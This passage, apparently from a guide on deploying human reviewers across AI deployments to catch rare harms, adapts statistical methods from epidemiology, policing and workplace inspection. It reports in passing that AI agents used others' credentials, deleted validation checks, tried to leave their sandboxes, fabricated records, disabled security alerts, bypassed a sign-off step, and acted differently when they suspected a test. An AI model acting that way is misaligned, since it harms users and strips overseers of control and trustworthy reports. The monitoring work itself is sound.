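Moving too soon also carries a risk, which Wang, Moe and colleagues (2020) describe for sewage testing in *Designing a typhoid environmental surveillance study*. They simulated two districts of Kolkata with a fixed sampling point at the pumping station and nine movable ones at groups of shared toilets. After every 12 weekly samples, their method dropped the two movable sites whose removal would have lost the fewest detections and tried two new ones. In some cases, this raised the median chance of detecting typhoid from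 45% to 90% within 20 updates. Updating after 8 samples adapts faster, but they warn that it is more likely to drop a valuable site by chance. At 12 weeks per update, however, 20 updates take more than four and a half years, and few AI deployments stay the same for that long.

When a deployment is known to have changed, for instance because a new model has replaced the old one or engineers have fixed the fault behind a run of incidents, the monitor can discard the old results rather than wait for them to fade, and start that deployment's record again.

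### Pulling small samples towards the average

Suppose reviewers have read 1,000 transcripts each from A, B and the coding agent (C), and found one harm, in C. D launched last week, and 250 reviews of it have found none. The raw rates are 1 in 1,000 for C and zero for the rest. Allocating by these rates would send every review to C, even though D's true rate is four times as high. There is about a one-in-four chance that 1,000 reviews of C find at least one harm while 250 reviews of D find none.

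*Shrinkage* moves each raw rate towards an overall average, and moves it further when fewer reviews stand behind it. A convenient tool is the *beta distribution*, which describes uncertainty about a rate. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a + b) and behaves like a record of a harms and b harmless reviews. Let the starting point, or *prior*, for every deployment be Beta(1, 1999), which corresponds to one harm in 2,000 reviews. After x harms in n reviews, the distribution becomes Beta(1 + x, 1999 + n − x), and the estimated rate is

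(1 + x)/(2000 + n).

This gives 2/3,000, or 1 in 1,500, for C and 1 in 2,250 for D. C's 1,000 reviews make up a third of the weight in its estimate and the prior makes up the rest, while D's 250 reviews make up only a ninth. C still ranks above D because shrinkage cannot replace evidence that nobody has collected. But C's estimate is now one and a half times D's, which is a reason to favour C without abandoning D.

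The prior should come from data where possible. *Empirical Bayes* methods estimate it from the spread of rates across all deployments. If rates differ widely, the prior should be weak, and if they are nearly alike, it should be strong. In the simulation by Hu and colleagues, detecting the rise to 2.5% took 17.5 days with a prior worth 10 tests and 7.9 days with one worth 1,950. But that prior matched the true normal rate in every county, which no monitor can count on. D shows the danger of a prior that is too strong. Its true rate is 1 in 500, but after 250 clean reviews, the distribution above gives only about a 1% chance that the rate is that high.

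The same formula works if x and n are decayed totals. When nobody reviews a deployment, its totals shrink and its estimate drifts back to the prior, so a deployment that looked safe a year ago stops looking unusually safe.

### Thompson sampling

The last step is to allocate reviews based on the estimates. Sending every review to the deployment with the highest estimate would give C all 1,000, so D's record could not be corrected. Dividing reviews in proportion to the estimates would give D a quarter of them, but would keep sending reviews to A long after it was clear that there was almost nothing to find there.

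*Thompson sampling* uses the whole distribution for each deployment:

1. Draw one random rate from each deployment's beta distribution.
2. Give the next review to the deployment with the highest draw.
3. If the review finds a harm, add 1 to the first number in that deployment's distribution. If not, add 1 to the second.
4. Repeat.

A monitor that plans weekly can make all 1,000 draws before the week starts and update its estimates afterwards. Each deployment then gets reviews in proportion to the probability, on current evidence, that its rate is the highest.

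| Deployment | Record | Shrunk estimate | Reviews next week (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 in 1,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 145 |
| B | 0 in 1,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 145 |
| C | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,500 | 480 |
| D | 0 in 250 | 1 in 2,250 | 230 |

D gets 230 reviews because its distribution is wide relative to its mean. Its standard deviation is as large as its estimate, while C's is about 70% of its estimate, though slightly larger in absolute terms. A random draw from D therefore exceeds one from C about a third of the time.

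Those 230 reviews have a 37% chance of finding at least one harm. If they find one, D's estimated harm rate rises to about 1 in 1,240 and D overtakes C. If they find none, the estimate falls to about 1 in 2,480 and D gets somewhat fewer reviews the following week. As the evidence accumulates, most of the review capacity moves to D.

### How it performs in disease testing

Thompson sampling is a *bandit algorithm*, a method for choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. Most of the evidence on its use for finding rare cases comes from simulated HIV testing. In *An Adaptive Approach to Locating Mobile HIV Testing Services* (Gonsalves, Crawford and colleagues, 2018), a mobile clinic chose one of three zones in each of 180 rounds. In 66% of 250 runs, Thompson sampling beat a rule that tested all zones equally for a while and then stayed with the best one. It found 15% more cases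 than that rule and came within about 10% of what a clinic with perfect knowledge would have found. The weakest method relied only on baseline prevalence and was never updated with its own results, much like a monitor whose allocation is fixed once from an old audit.

Adaptive search methods fall further short of perfect information when there are more places to look. In *Bayesian adaptive algorithms for locating HIV mobile testing services*, Gonsalves, Copple and colleagues (2018) simulated a city of 36 zones, about a fifth of them hotspots. Each day for 180 days, a clinic chose one zone and did 25 tests there. Over 250 runs, a clinic with perfect information found 142 cases on average. Thompson sampling found 78, or 55.1% as many. A statistical model that also shared information between zones found 93, or 65.3%, and beat Thompson sampling in 80% of runs. With 16 zones, the two methods did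 not differ significantly.

The researchers had built the second model to exploit similarity between neighbouring zones, yet its advantage did not grow when they made neighbours more alike. They suggest that it may have gained from learning a common average for the whole city, which is a form of shrinkage. Their version of Thompson sampling did not use a common average. It started every zone at Beta(1, 1), which has a mean of 50%, although no zone had more than 3% of people with undetected infections. After a full day of 25 negative tests, a zone's estimate was still 3.7%, higher than any zone's true rate, so the method was bound to spend many days ruling out poor zones. The same flat prior would do far worse with AI harms. After 1,000 clean reviews, it would put A's rate at about 1 in 1,000, which is 20 times too high.

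The scale also differs. A day of testing in the worst HIV zones found 0.75 cases on average, while a team would need 375 reviews to expect as many harms in D. A simulation of 180 such days corresponds to more than a year of work for a team that does 1,000 reviews a week. Gonsalves and colleagues also did not let the hotspots drift and left out the cost of moving the clinic, and both choices would make adaptive testing look better than it may be in practice. *Using Bandit Algorithms to Maximize SARS-CoV-2 Case-Finding* (Rayo, Faulkner and colleagues, 2023) later applied bandit algorithms in the field.

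The largest working example is Greece's border testing in the summer of 2020, when about 2 in 1,000 travellers carried the coronavirus without symptoms, the same as the harm rate in D. In *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues describe a system that grouped arrivals by country, region, age and gender, estimated each group's rate from recent test results with an empirical Bayes method, and reserved some tests for groups with little data. They estimate that in August and September it caught 1.85 times as many infected travellers as random testing would have. The ratio dropped to 1.36 in October, when arrivals fell and Greece could test a larger share of them, so targeting helped more when tests were scarcer. These ratios come from a statistical reconstruction, not a trial. The system also used travellers' characteristics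 to define its groups, so the results don't show how well following recent cases would work on its own.

The paper also reports that testing in proportion to published cases per head in a traveller's home country would have found only 69% as many infections in the peak season. Predictions of which countries' travellers were high-risk, based on published cases, deaths and testing figures, were hardly better than guessing. The published figures came from different people, mostly those with symptoms, and typically lagged by nine days. A company that allocates its reviews by press reports or public databases of AI incidents should expect a similar mismatch, since those describe other users, other settings and often older models. The company's own recent reviews are a better guide, even if there are few of them.

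### Last month's worst deployment

The deployment with the highest observed harm rate this month will usually have a lower one next month, whatever anybody does. Suppose a bank runs 20 assistants, all with a true harm rate of 1 in 2,000, and reviews 250 outputs from each every month. In a typical month, reviewers will find a harm in two or three of the assistants, whose observed rates will then be at least 1 in 250, eight times the true rate. Next month, those same assistants will again average one harm per 2,000 reviews. This is *regression to the mean*, which happens because an extreme result is partly due to luck that does not carry over.

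The bank can move reviews to assistants that are no more harmful than the others, then wrongly credit the extra scrutiny when their incidents fall. Workplace inspectors also face the first risk. OSHA tends to prioritize workplaces with high past injury rates, but Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2024) point out in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* that these are not necessarily the most hazardous workplaces today.

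Shrinking the estimate toward the prior mean corrects most of the exaggeration. With the Beta(1, 1999) prior, one harm in 250 reviews gives an estimate of 1 in 1,125, so the exaggeration falls from eightfold to less than twofold. It also helps to judge a suspect deployment only on reviews made after the incident that drew attention to it. At these rates, new evidence accumulates slowly, so a single harm should lead to some extra reviews, not to the conclusion that the deployment is unusually risky.

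### When attention produces the incidents

Reviewers find harms only where they look, so allocating review by where they have recently found harms can keep sending them back to the same places. The best analysis of this problem is a study of policing, *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), which examines software that sends officers to areas where earlier records show the most crime. It separates *discovered* incidents, which officers find on patrol, from *reported* incidents, which residents call in. Only discovered incidents depend directly on where officers go.

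In their model, an urn contains red and black balls, one colour for each of two areas. Each day, a ball drawn at random determines where the single officer goes. The ball is then put back, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour is added. When both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols is random, and its likely range depends only on how many balls of each colour were in the urn at the start. The system never detects that the areas are alike. When the rates differ at all, even 11% against 10%, the split moves towards sending every patrol to the area with the higher rate.

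The second result, in which every review ends up in the worst deployment, is the right outcome if the only goal is to find the most harms. Ensign and colleagues assume a different goal, dividing patrols in proportion to crime. The loop can also take extremely long to reach its limit. If two areas have rates of 10% and 11% and start with equal counts, a rough calculation suggests that recorded crimes must reach about 30 billion times the starting count before nine in ten patrols go to the worse area. Until then, early luck affects the split far more than the true rates do. This is the more realistic danger in monitoring for rare harms, where the first find may come months before the second.

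The paper's correction is to count discovered incidents less where patrols are frequent. If officers go to one area 90% of the time, the system discards 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other area. In simulations with data from Oakland, California, the uncorrected urn model sent every patrol to the busier of two areas, although sending 56.7% there would have matched the crime rates. The corrected model settled near 56.7%. Including residents' reports reduced the skew but did not eliminate it. By the paper's formula, giving reports and discoveries equal weight would still send about 60% of patrols to the busier area.

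A monitor of rare harms has too few finds to discard any. It can instead weight each find in inverse proportion to how often reviewers looked, which has the same effect and is close to dividing finds by reviews. Ranking deployments by harms per review therefore removes the simplest form of the loop. Every deployment still needs some reviews, because one with none has no rate. A later section covers how many reviews to choose at random.

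Dividing finds by reviews doesn't help when attention changes what a review can find. Engineers tune the screen on failures already known from D, reviewers get quicker at spotting D's tricks, and the account manager asks D's customers to report anything odd. D's finds per review then rise while its harm rate stays the same. Ensign and colleagues assume that discovered and reported incidents both track the true crime rate, and warn that their corrections might not work otherwise. A monitor can keep its comparisons fair by putting a small sample from every deployment through the same version of the screen and the same review instructions, and ranking deployments on that sample alone.

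### Stuck on the first hotspot

Even an algorithm with exploration built in can become absorbed by one problem. The method that Hu and colleagues tested for COVID-19 keeps a running score for each county, known as a CUSUM (cumulative sum). Let p be the normal rate, q the raised rate that the monitor wants to catch, and X the number of positives in c tests. The new score is

W = max(previous W, 0) + X ln(q/p) + (c − X) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

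Positive tests raise a county's score and negative tests lower it. An alarm sounds when any county's score passes a threshold. The method allocates the next day's tests by summing each county's expected contribution and its standard deviation, so counties with high or uncertain rates tend to get more tests. It assigns the tests one at a time, each to the county where it adds most.

With 3,900 tests a day and one county rising from 1% to 2.5%, this method took 7.9 days to raise the alarm. An even split took 14.9 days, and dividing the tests among the 20 counties with the highest scores took 10.4. All three methods had the same false alarm rate. When the county rose to 5%, the delays were 2.9, 3.3 and 2.9 days respectively, so adaptive allocation mattered mainly for changes that were hard to detect.

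Nearly all the changes in AI deployments will be hard to see. With p at 1 in 2,000 and q at 1 in 500, one harm adds about 1.39 to the score and each clean review subtracts 0.0015, so about 920 clean reviews cancel one harm. At the threshold of 6.5 that the researchers used for Washington State, D would need about 5,000 reviews on average to set off the alarm. A monitor would have to find its own threshold by simulation, but the wait would probably still last weeks.

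All of those simulations had a single hotspot. Hu and colleagues report that when there are several, their algorithm concentrates on the first one with a high risk. A second harm that starts in B while D's score is climbing would get few reviews until D's alarm, and possibly after it. They address this by removing the alerted region and restarting the algorithm on the others.

A monitor can do the same by giving D to a separate team with a fixed number of reviews and dividing the rest among A, B and C as if D did not exist. D must keep those reviews until someone has fixed the fault, because otherwise the alarm would end the monitoring of the most harmful deployment. The restart also comes too late for a harm that begins elsewhere before the first alarm. Capping any one deployment's share protects against that from the start, but it lowers the expected number of finds. If D may take no more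 than 500 of the 1,000 reviews and the other three split the remainder equally, that number falls from 2 a week to about 1.1.

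## Allocating by risk factors

When D launches, it has no incident record, but the monitor already knows that it is new, uses tools and can reach the web. A risk score turns such facts into an estimate of harm before the first review. Building and using one takes five steps:

1. List features of each deployment that someone can record without waiting for incidents, and that could plausibly change how often harm occurs or how much damage it does.
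2. Estimate how far each feature multiplies the harm rate and, separately, the damage per harm.
3. Multiply these estimates together to get a score for each deployment.
4. Check the score's predictions against what reviewers find.
5. Turn the scores into shares of the review capacity.

### Building the score

Suppose the monitor uses A as its baseline, with 1 harm in 20,000 transcripts. It estimates that open-ended use multiplies the harm rate by 3, tool use by 5, web access by 3 and a launch in the past three months by 2. B then scores 3, C scores 5 and D scores 5 × 3 × 2 = 30. These scores imply harm rates of about 1 in 6,700 for B, 1 in 4,000 for C and 1 in 670 for D. The true rates are 1 in 5,000, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 500, so the scores rank the deployments correctly but understate the rates for B, C and D. If harms differ in severity, the monitor also multiplies each score by the preventable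 damage per harm.

Multiplying risk factors assumes that each has the same effect whatever the others are, which is doubtful when factors overlap. For example, agents with web access also tend to run for longer, so estimating a multiplier for each feature separately and applying both may count the same risk twice. A statistical model that fits all the factors together avoids this, but only if enough deployments have one feature without the other.

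Rare harms leave little data for estimating risk factors. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate-severity alerts, many of them from the company's own deliberate tests. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, so nobody could use that record to estimate a risk factor for the most severe harms.

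When at least a few incidents are known, a *case-control* comparison, a method from epidemiology, can help identify risk factors. It compares how often a feature appears in harmful transcripts and in ordinary ones. Suppose the agent had been refused a permission in 12 of 20 harmful transcripts and in 20 of 200 transcripts chosen at random. The odds are 12 to 8 in the first group and 20 to 180 in the second, which gives an odds ratio of 13.5. For rare harms, this is close to the ratio of harm rates. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 37, which is enough to show that the feature matters but not to estimate its multiplier precisely. The comparison would mislead if reviewers had found the 20 harms by looking mainly at transcripts with refused permissions.

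### Checking calibration

A score is *calibrated* if deployments it puts at 1 in 1,000 produce about one harm per 1,000 transcripts. With 250 reviews a week in each of the four deployments, the scores above predict about 10 finds in 20 weeks, and the true rates produce about 14. Chance could easily explain that gap. C's score predicts 1.25 finds and its true rate produces 2.5, so this twofold error would take much longer to detect.

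Someone who monitors many deployments can pool them to test the score, for instance by comparing the number of harms predicted with the number found among deployments that score above 10. They can also test it on milder harms, which are more common, but this helps only if the same factors lead to both mild and severe harms.

### Three ways to turn scores into reviews

The same scores can produce very different allocations. The table compares three rules, first with the true harm rates and then with the rates of C and D swapped, so that the scores rank the wrong deployment first.

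| Rule | A | B | C | D | Average finds a week | Average finds if C and D swapped rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to score | 26 | 77 | 128 | 769 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Two tiers, equal shares within each | 100 | 100 | 400 | 400 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Everything to the top score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Sending all reviews to the top-scoring deployment finds the most harms if the ranking is right and the fewest if it is wrong. It ignores how far ahead the top deployment is, so a score of 30 against 29 gives the same allocation as 30 against 5. Proportional shares depend on the ratios between scores, so errors in the multipliers directly affect how many reviews each deployment gets. Tiers need only a rough judgement of which deployments are riskier, but they give C as many reviews as D, and a slight change in score at a tier boundary can quadruple a deployment's reviews.

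Tiers are a sensible start when most multipliers are guesses. A monitor can move towards proportional shares as it gathers evidence that the scores are calibrated.

### Evidence for individual factors

Much of the published evidence comes from incident collections. These record what went wrong but not how many similar deployments ran without trouble, so they cannot be used to estimate harm rates.

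**Autonomy.** Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 public incidents by how much the AI system did between points of human involvement. All 12 kinds of failure they identified occurred at both low and high autonomy, but the consequences differed. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot kept declaring its love to a journalist, the journalist could end the exchange by closing the window. When Amazon's Kiro agent bypassed a two-person sign-off and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours, the outage affected people who had never used the agent. The study therefore supports using autonomy to estimate the severity of harm more than its rate. The study could divide autonomy into only two bands, because incident reports seldom record approval rules or what an agent had permission to do.

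*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) found real harm more often in records about more autonomous systems, but this pattern may reflect how each event became public. Among 336 public records in which a generative AI system had acted, real harm occurred in 8% of those about assistants, 8% of those about agents that need approval, 24% of those about semi-autonomous agents and 54% of those about fully autonomous ones. Across the whole registry, researchers' demonstrations and reports of vulnerabilities almost never involved real harm (5 of 285), while attacks in the wild and spontaneous failures usually did (179 of 202). Only two records about agents that need approval were attacks in the wild or spontaneous failures, compared with 33 about fully autonomous agents. Using the percentages as multipliers would therefore be a mistake.

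**Task length.** A longer task has more steps that could cause harm. If each step has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing harm, a five-step task has a harm rate of 1 in 20,000 and a 200-step task has one of 1 in 500. But if the longer transcript also takes 40 times as long to read, reviewers will find no more harms per hour by reading long transcripts than short ones. Whether the risk per step rises or falls during a long task is a matter of judgement.

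Tasks that an agent cannot complete within its permitted scope are a promising risk factor, and a monitor could record them by counting refused permissions. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reviews 22 incidents, only one of them in deployment. In six, the agent could not complete its task within that scope, and in nine others the reports do not make clear whether it could. The review has no comparison group of impossible tasks that ended harmlessly, so it cannot show how much such tasks raise the risk.

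**Tool and internet access.** Web access exposes an agent to hostile instructions, and tools let it act on them. The registry contains 110 attacks or attempted attacks in the wild, but also 92 failures that no attacker triggered, 87 of which did real harm. A monitor should therefore score what an agent can change as well as what it can read. The size of either multiplier is a matter of judgement.

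**Existing safeguards.** *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreates agent incidents in experiments and counts a feature as a cause only if changing that feature alone reduces harm. Harm fell for all five models tested when a note after each tool output stated the hazard and its consequence. In 64 of 164 harmful sessions, the agent had read output that showed the hazard, such as a list of empty placeholder files, and went ahead anyway. A deployment that gives explicit warnings at the moment of action should therefore get a lower risk score than one where the agent has to infer the danger. An approval step should get less credit until someone has tested it, as the Kiro case shows.

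**User population.** In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), having 10% biased users was enough to make a model more dishonest. This matters mainly for deployments whose developers train on user feedback. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports similar findings and cautions that simulated users may lack the noise and inconsistency of real ones. Apart from these findings, the belief that anonymous members of the public are riskier than vetted employees rests on judgement.

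How reliably a model refuses harmful requests depends on their subject matter. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) reports that one configuration of Mistral-Large complied with 4% of requests for harassment, 27% of those about chemical or biological harm and 72% of those for misinformation. Another configuration complied with under 4% of the chemical and biological requests but still complied with 45% of the misinformation requests. A multiplier for subject matter therefore has to be measured on the model in use. It also has to account for how often people make each kind of request, which a benchmark cannot measure.

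**Novelty.** New models and settings plausibly need closer watching because reviewers have seen less of them and engineers tuned the screens on earlier behaviour. OpenAI likewise warns that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. The twofold multiplier in the example is still a guess, but tests before release can replace some of the guesswork with measurement.

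### Measuring risk before release

One way to predict a new model's harm rate is to replay old conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI removes identifying details from real conversations and has the new model write the next response. It estimates how often the model misbehaves, then repeats the measurement after release to check the prediction.

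Replay is harder for agents because their actions change what happens next. OpenAI has a second language model imitate the tools' responses. Nubank, a digital bank, tests its customer-service agents in a similar way, according to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026). Its simulated conversations have exposed faulty tool calls, and a batch of 100 takes under ten minutes. But Nubank uses mock-ups in place of any tools that could change something, so the tests do not cover side effects. Simulated scores are therefore least reliable for deployments like D, where side effects may be the main danger.

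Replay also needs as many samples as random review does, which at A's harm rate means tens of thousands.

### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* reduces that number. It draws responses from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then corrects for the alteration. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply it to the chance that a model responds harmfully to a given request c. They draw k responses x₁, …, xₖ from the altered model and calculate

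Q(c) = (1/k) Σ [p(xⱼ | c) / q(xⱼ | c)] h(xⱼ, c).

Here p is the probability that the original model would write response xⱼ, q is the probability that the altered model would, and h is 1 if an automated judge finds the response harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the probability of a harmful response is 1 in 10,000 under the original model and 1 in 10 under the altered one, and that each harmful response becomes more likely by the same factor. About 50 of 500 draws from the altered model will be harmful, and each counts as one thousandth of a harm. The estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 draws from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful responses.

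The researchers build the altered model by taking the difference between average internal activations on unsafe and safe examples and adding it to the original model's activations as it writes. If they add too much, the estimate becomes erratic, because the altered model may seldom write the harmful responses that the original would give, and a few samples then receive most of the weight. They limit this problem by blending the two models or by switching back to the original after the opening words.

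The researchers tested the method on 313 harmful requests and five fairly small open models. It matched the results of plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. The experiments also show why one response per request is a poor basis for a score. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful responses to 1.6% of the requests when sampled once. After 10,000 attempts per request, Llama responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them and Qwen to 64%.

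Q(c) describes a single request, so a monitor has to average it over a deployment's requests. If 1 request in 1,000 has a 1% chance of a harmful response and the rest have none, the harm rate is 1 in 100,000. The probability can also depend on how a request is worded. For one request to the model Phi-4, an ordinary paraphrase raised the estimated probability from about one in a million to 19%. A monitor should therefore sample requests from the deployment itself.

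Angell and colleagues also predict the worst case among n new requests. If F(t) is the share of requests whose harm probability is at most t, the chance that at least one new request exceeds t is

1 − F(t)ⁿ.

The predictions matched the held-out data well. However, the researchers had split 7,725 paraphrases of 309 requests at random, so almost every held-out paraphrase had other versions of the same request in the data used to make the predictions. A deployment whose users raise new subjects would be a harder test.

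The method also needs the model's weights, which most customers and regulators don't have, and it repeats any mistakes the judge makes. The tests covered single responses from models without extended reasoning, so they provide no direct evidence about agents such as C and D.

### Other estimators for rare failures

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample responses from the unaltered model. They pause many responses partway through, group them by how likely they seem to turn harmful, and copy some while dropping others so that rare groups that seem likely to turn harmful get more continuations. Each copy carries a share of the original response's probability, and the estimate is the total probability carried by the responses that end up harmful.

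The estimate is correct on average however the responses are grouped, but poor grouping wastes samples. For one story prompt, the best versions needed about half as many samples as plain sampling, while a version that grouped responses only by their current toxicity needed more than twice as many. The method's advantage is clearer when the definition of harm changes. After Liu and colleagues broadened their definition and reused the old samples, importance sampling underestimated the probability by 58%, while weighted ensemble sampling's errors ranged from 1% to 14%. This would be useful when a monitor has just detected a new kind of harm and its scores need updating without repeating every test.

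Many customers run fine-tuned models, which have been trained further for a particular purpose. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) presents a way to estimate how often a model fails when fine-tuning has made the failure rarer. The method reverses the fine-tuning until the failure is common enough to measure, checks about 1,000 outputs at that point, calculates how fast the failure rate is changing and extrapolates back to the real model. Of 41 estimates, 37 fell within a factor of three of direct counts, for rates as low as a few in 100,000. The worst two were about five times too high and eight times too low. All the tests used short pieces of code from one small model, and the method needs token probabilities from the model before and after fine-tuning.

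An outsider who can only send prompts has fewer options. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used a separate model to generate artificial prompts and searched for increasingly extreme responses. They tested for excessively long and repetitive output. Their probabilities can be used to compare models on the same prompts, but they state that these are not estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment.

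An estimate of zero is dangerous in a risk score because a proportional rule then gives the deployment no reviews. Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that some estimators collapse to zero for the rarest events. In their tests on very small models, the best estimator depended on whether underestimates or overestimates were worse. A monitor can avoid a score of zero by using the upper limit from the rule of three.

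### Auditor agents

These estimators measure failures that someone has already defined. To look for others, OpenAI uses auditor agents, which it described in December 2026. It gives them considerable computing power to explore how a model might misbehave. An auditor changes the task or environment, observes the model's response and adapts its next attempt. The auditors are meant to expose failures that are too rare to appear in routine traffic, that existing tests do not cover, or that would be too harmful to wait for.

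According to OpenAI, auditors have caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and trying to get out of their isolated environment to recover lost data. Models have also fabricated replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI checks these findings and, when one exposes a gap in its tests, turns it into a fixed test for comparing models.

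An audit can show that a failure is possible but not how often it occurs, because the auditor keeps changing the conditions to provoke it. Audits help a monitor mainly by suggesting risk factors. The findings above are good reasons to record whether an agent can reach other people's credentials or edit the checks on its own work.

OpenAI warns that findings from its internal use may not generalize to other deployments. Results from artificial tests may not generalize either, because models may recognize the tests and behave differently. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more in production than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in production. Tests may therefore be useful for ranking models even when the rates they measure are wrong, which is another reason to begin with tiers.

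### Where scores go wrong

Risk factors chosen from past incidents miss whatever the people recording those incidents missed. A score based on recorded alerts would have treated Anthropic's unmonitored contractor traffic as safe. Public collections of incidents are also biased. When Kumar and colleagues removed the ten largest sources from their 336 records, the share with real harm rose from 24% to 40%. Tests can have gaps too. All 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a set of security tests for agents, involve an attacker, so a score based on them would miss failures that happen without one.

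A monitor can reduce this problem by estimating multipliers from randomly chosen transcripts where it has enough. It can also add factors for what a deployment can do, such as deleting data or spending money, even if no deployment has yet caused harm that way. Labelling each multiplier as measured or judged shows which ones most need testing.

Scores also become outdated. A chat product that gains access to a payment system keeps its old score until someone updates it, and the mix of requests may change even when the software doesn't. The monitor should recalculate a score automatically whenever the model, tools or permissions change, and re-estimate it regularly from a current sample of requests. More finds than a score predicts also suggest that it may be wrong. Under the proportional rule above, B gets about 2,000 reviews in half a year. If its score were right, the chance of two or more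 finds in that time would be less than 4%, so a second find is a good reason to reassess B.

Unforeseen harms are the hardest problem, because no factor on the list describes them. In one case OpenAI disclosed, an agent disabled security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as covering monitoring notifications too. Probably nobody would have listed that misunderstanding in advance, but a broad factor for the power to change security settings would still have raised the deployment's score. Reviewers should also be able to report anything odd, even if it fits no category on their form, and some reviews should go to deployments with low scores. When an unfamiliar harm turns up, the monitor can compare its features with those of ordinary transcripts and add a factor for the next round.

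## Comparing the two rules and combining them

Allocating 1,000 reviews by past incidents can divide them in nearly the opposite way from allocating them by risk factors. Suppose that over the past 12 weeks reviewers have made 1,250 reviews of customer service (A), 9,000 of general chat (B), 1,500 of the coding agent (C) and 250 of the new web agent (D), which launched last week. They have found three harms in B, one in C and none in A or D.

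A simple incident rule divides next week's reviews in proportion to those counts. A simple risk rule ranks the deployments by the earlier score, with D first and A last, and gives them 400, 300, 200 and 100 reviews from first to last.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Average finds a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent incidents | 0 | 750 | 250 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Risk ranking | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 1.0 |
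| Equal shares | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 0.69 |

The incident rule finds less than half as many harms as an equal split because it assigns no reviewers to D. It also ranks B too high, since B's three harms came from six times as many reviews as C's one harm. Dividing each deployment's harms by its number of reviews would put C ahead of B and raise the average to 0.4 harms found a week, but D would still get no reviewers. Even a risk ranking with the four deployments in exactly the wrong order would find 0.38 a week.

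Now suppose that users of B start sharing a prompt that gets past the model's refusals, and B's harm rate rises to 1 in 100 while the risk scores stay the same. The incident rule now finds 7.6 harms a week on average, compared with 3.0 for the risk ranking and 3.1 for equal shares. The risk ranking finds the fewest because it puts B third and gives it fewer reviews than an equal split would. The incident rule finds more harms than the risk ranking whenever B's harm rate is above about 1 in 660.

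The incident rule was lucky, though, that the jump came in the deployment it was already watching. The same jump could have come anywhere.

| Rule | Jump in A | Jump in B | Jump in C | Jump in D | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent incidents | 0.3 | 7.6 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Risk ranking | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Equal shares | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 3.0 |

If past incidents are no guide to where the next jump will come, the incident rule does worst on average.

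### When each rule does better

Which rule finds more harms depends mostly on how long the harm persists. Suppose A's rate jumps to 1 in 100. The incident rule gives A no reviews until users report something, which takes four weeks. It then moves B's 750 reviews to A and keeps them there until four weeks after the jump ends. Over the whole period, the incident rule finds more harms than the risk ranking only if the jump lasts about six weeks or longer. It therefore works well when a customer misuses a product for months, but not when engineers fix a fault within two weeks, because the fault is gone before the reviews move.

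The incident rule also needs enough incidents to compare harm rates reliably. If B and C had received equal numbers of reviews, finding three harms in B and one in C would give a 95% confidence interval for B's rate from a quarter of C's to more than 150 times C's. Finding thirty harms in B and ten in C would narrow the interval to between about 1.4 and 7 times C's rate. A monitor of minor policy violations may find that many in a month, but a monitor of severe harms may never find that many.

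The risk ranking depends on the quality of the score, but the score doesn't have to be very good. A random ranking would find 0.69 harms a week on average, the same as equal shares, so any score that is right more often than wrong is an improvement. If C and D swapped harm rates and the ranking stayed the same, it would still find 0.85 harms a week. A score does real damage only when it is systematically wrong, for instance when it gives a low rating to every deployment where people click through an approval step without reading.

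Risk factors matter more when many deployments are new. A company that launches an agent every month will always have some with no record, so it has to judge those by their risk factors. A bank whose dozen assistants have hardly changed in two years can rely much more on what it has already found in them.

### A test on workplace inspections

No one appears to have published a comparison of the two rules on AI deployments. The nearest test comes from workplace safety. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimated how many injuries OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, would have prevented if it had used other methods to choose which workplaces to inspect.

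From 1999 to 2014, OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting programme followed a slow version of the incident rule. Each year, it ranked workplaces in hazardous industries by the rate of serious injuries they had reported for two years earlier. About 3,500 workplaces with the highest rates went on a primary list, and the next 7,000 or so went on a secondary one. When a local office could not inspect every workplace on a list, software chose at random which ones it would inspect. This allowed Johnson and colleagues to compare inspected workplaces with similar ones that were not chosen. They estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction.

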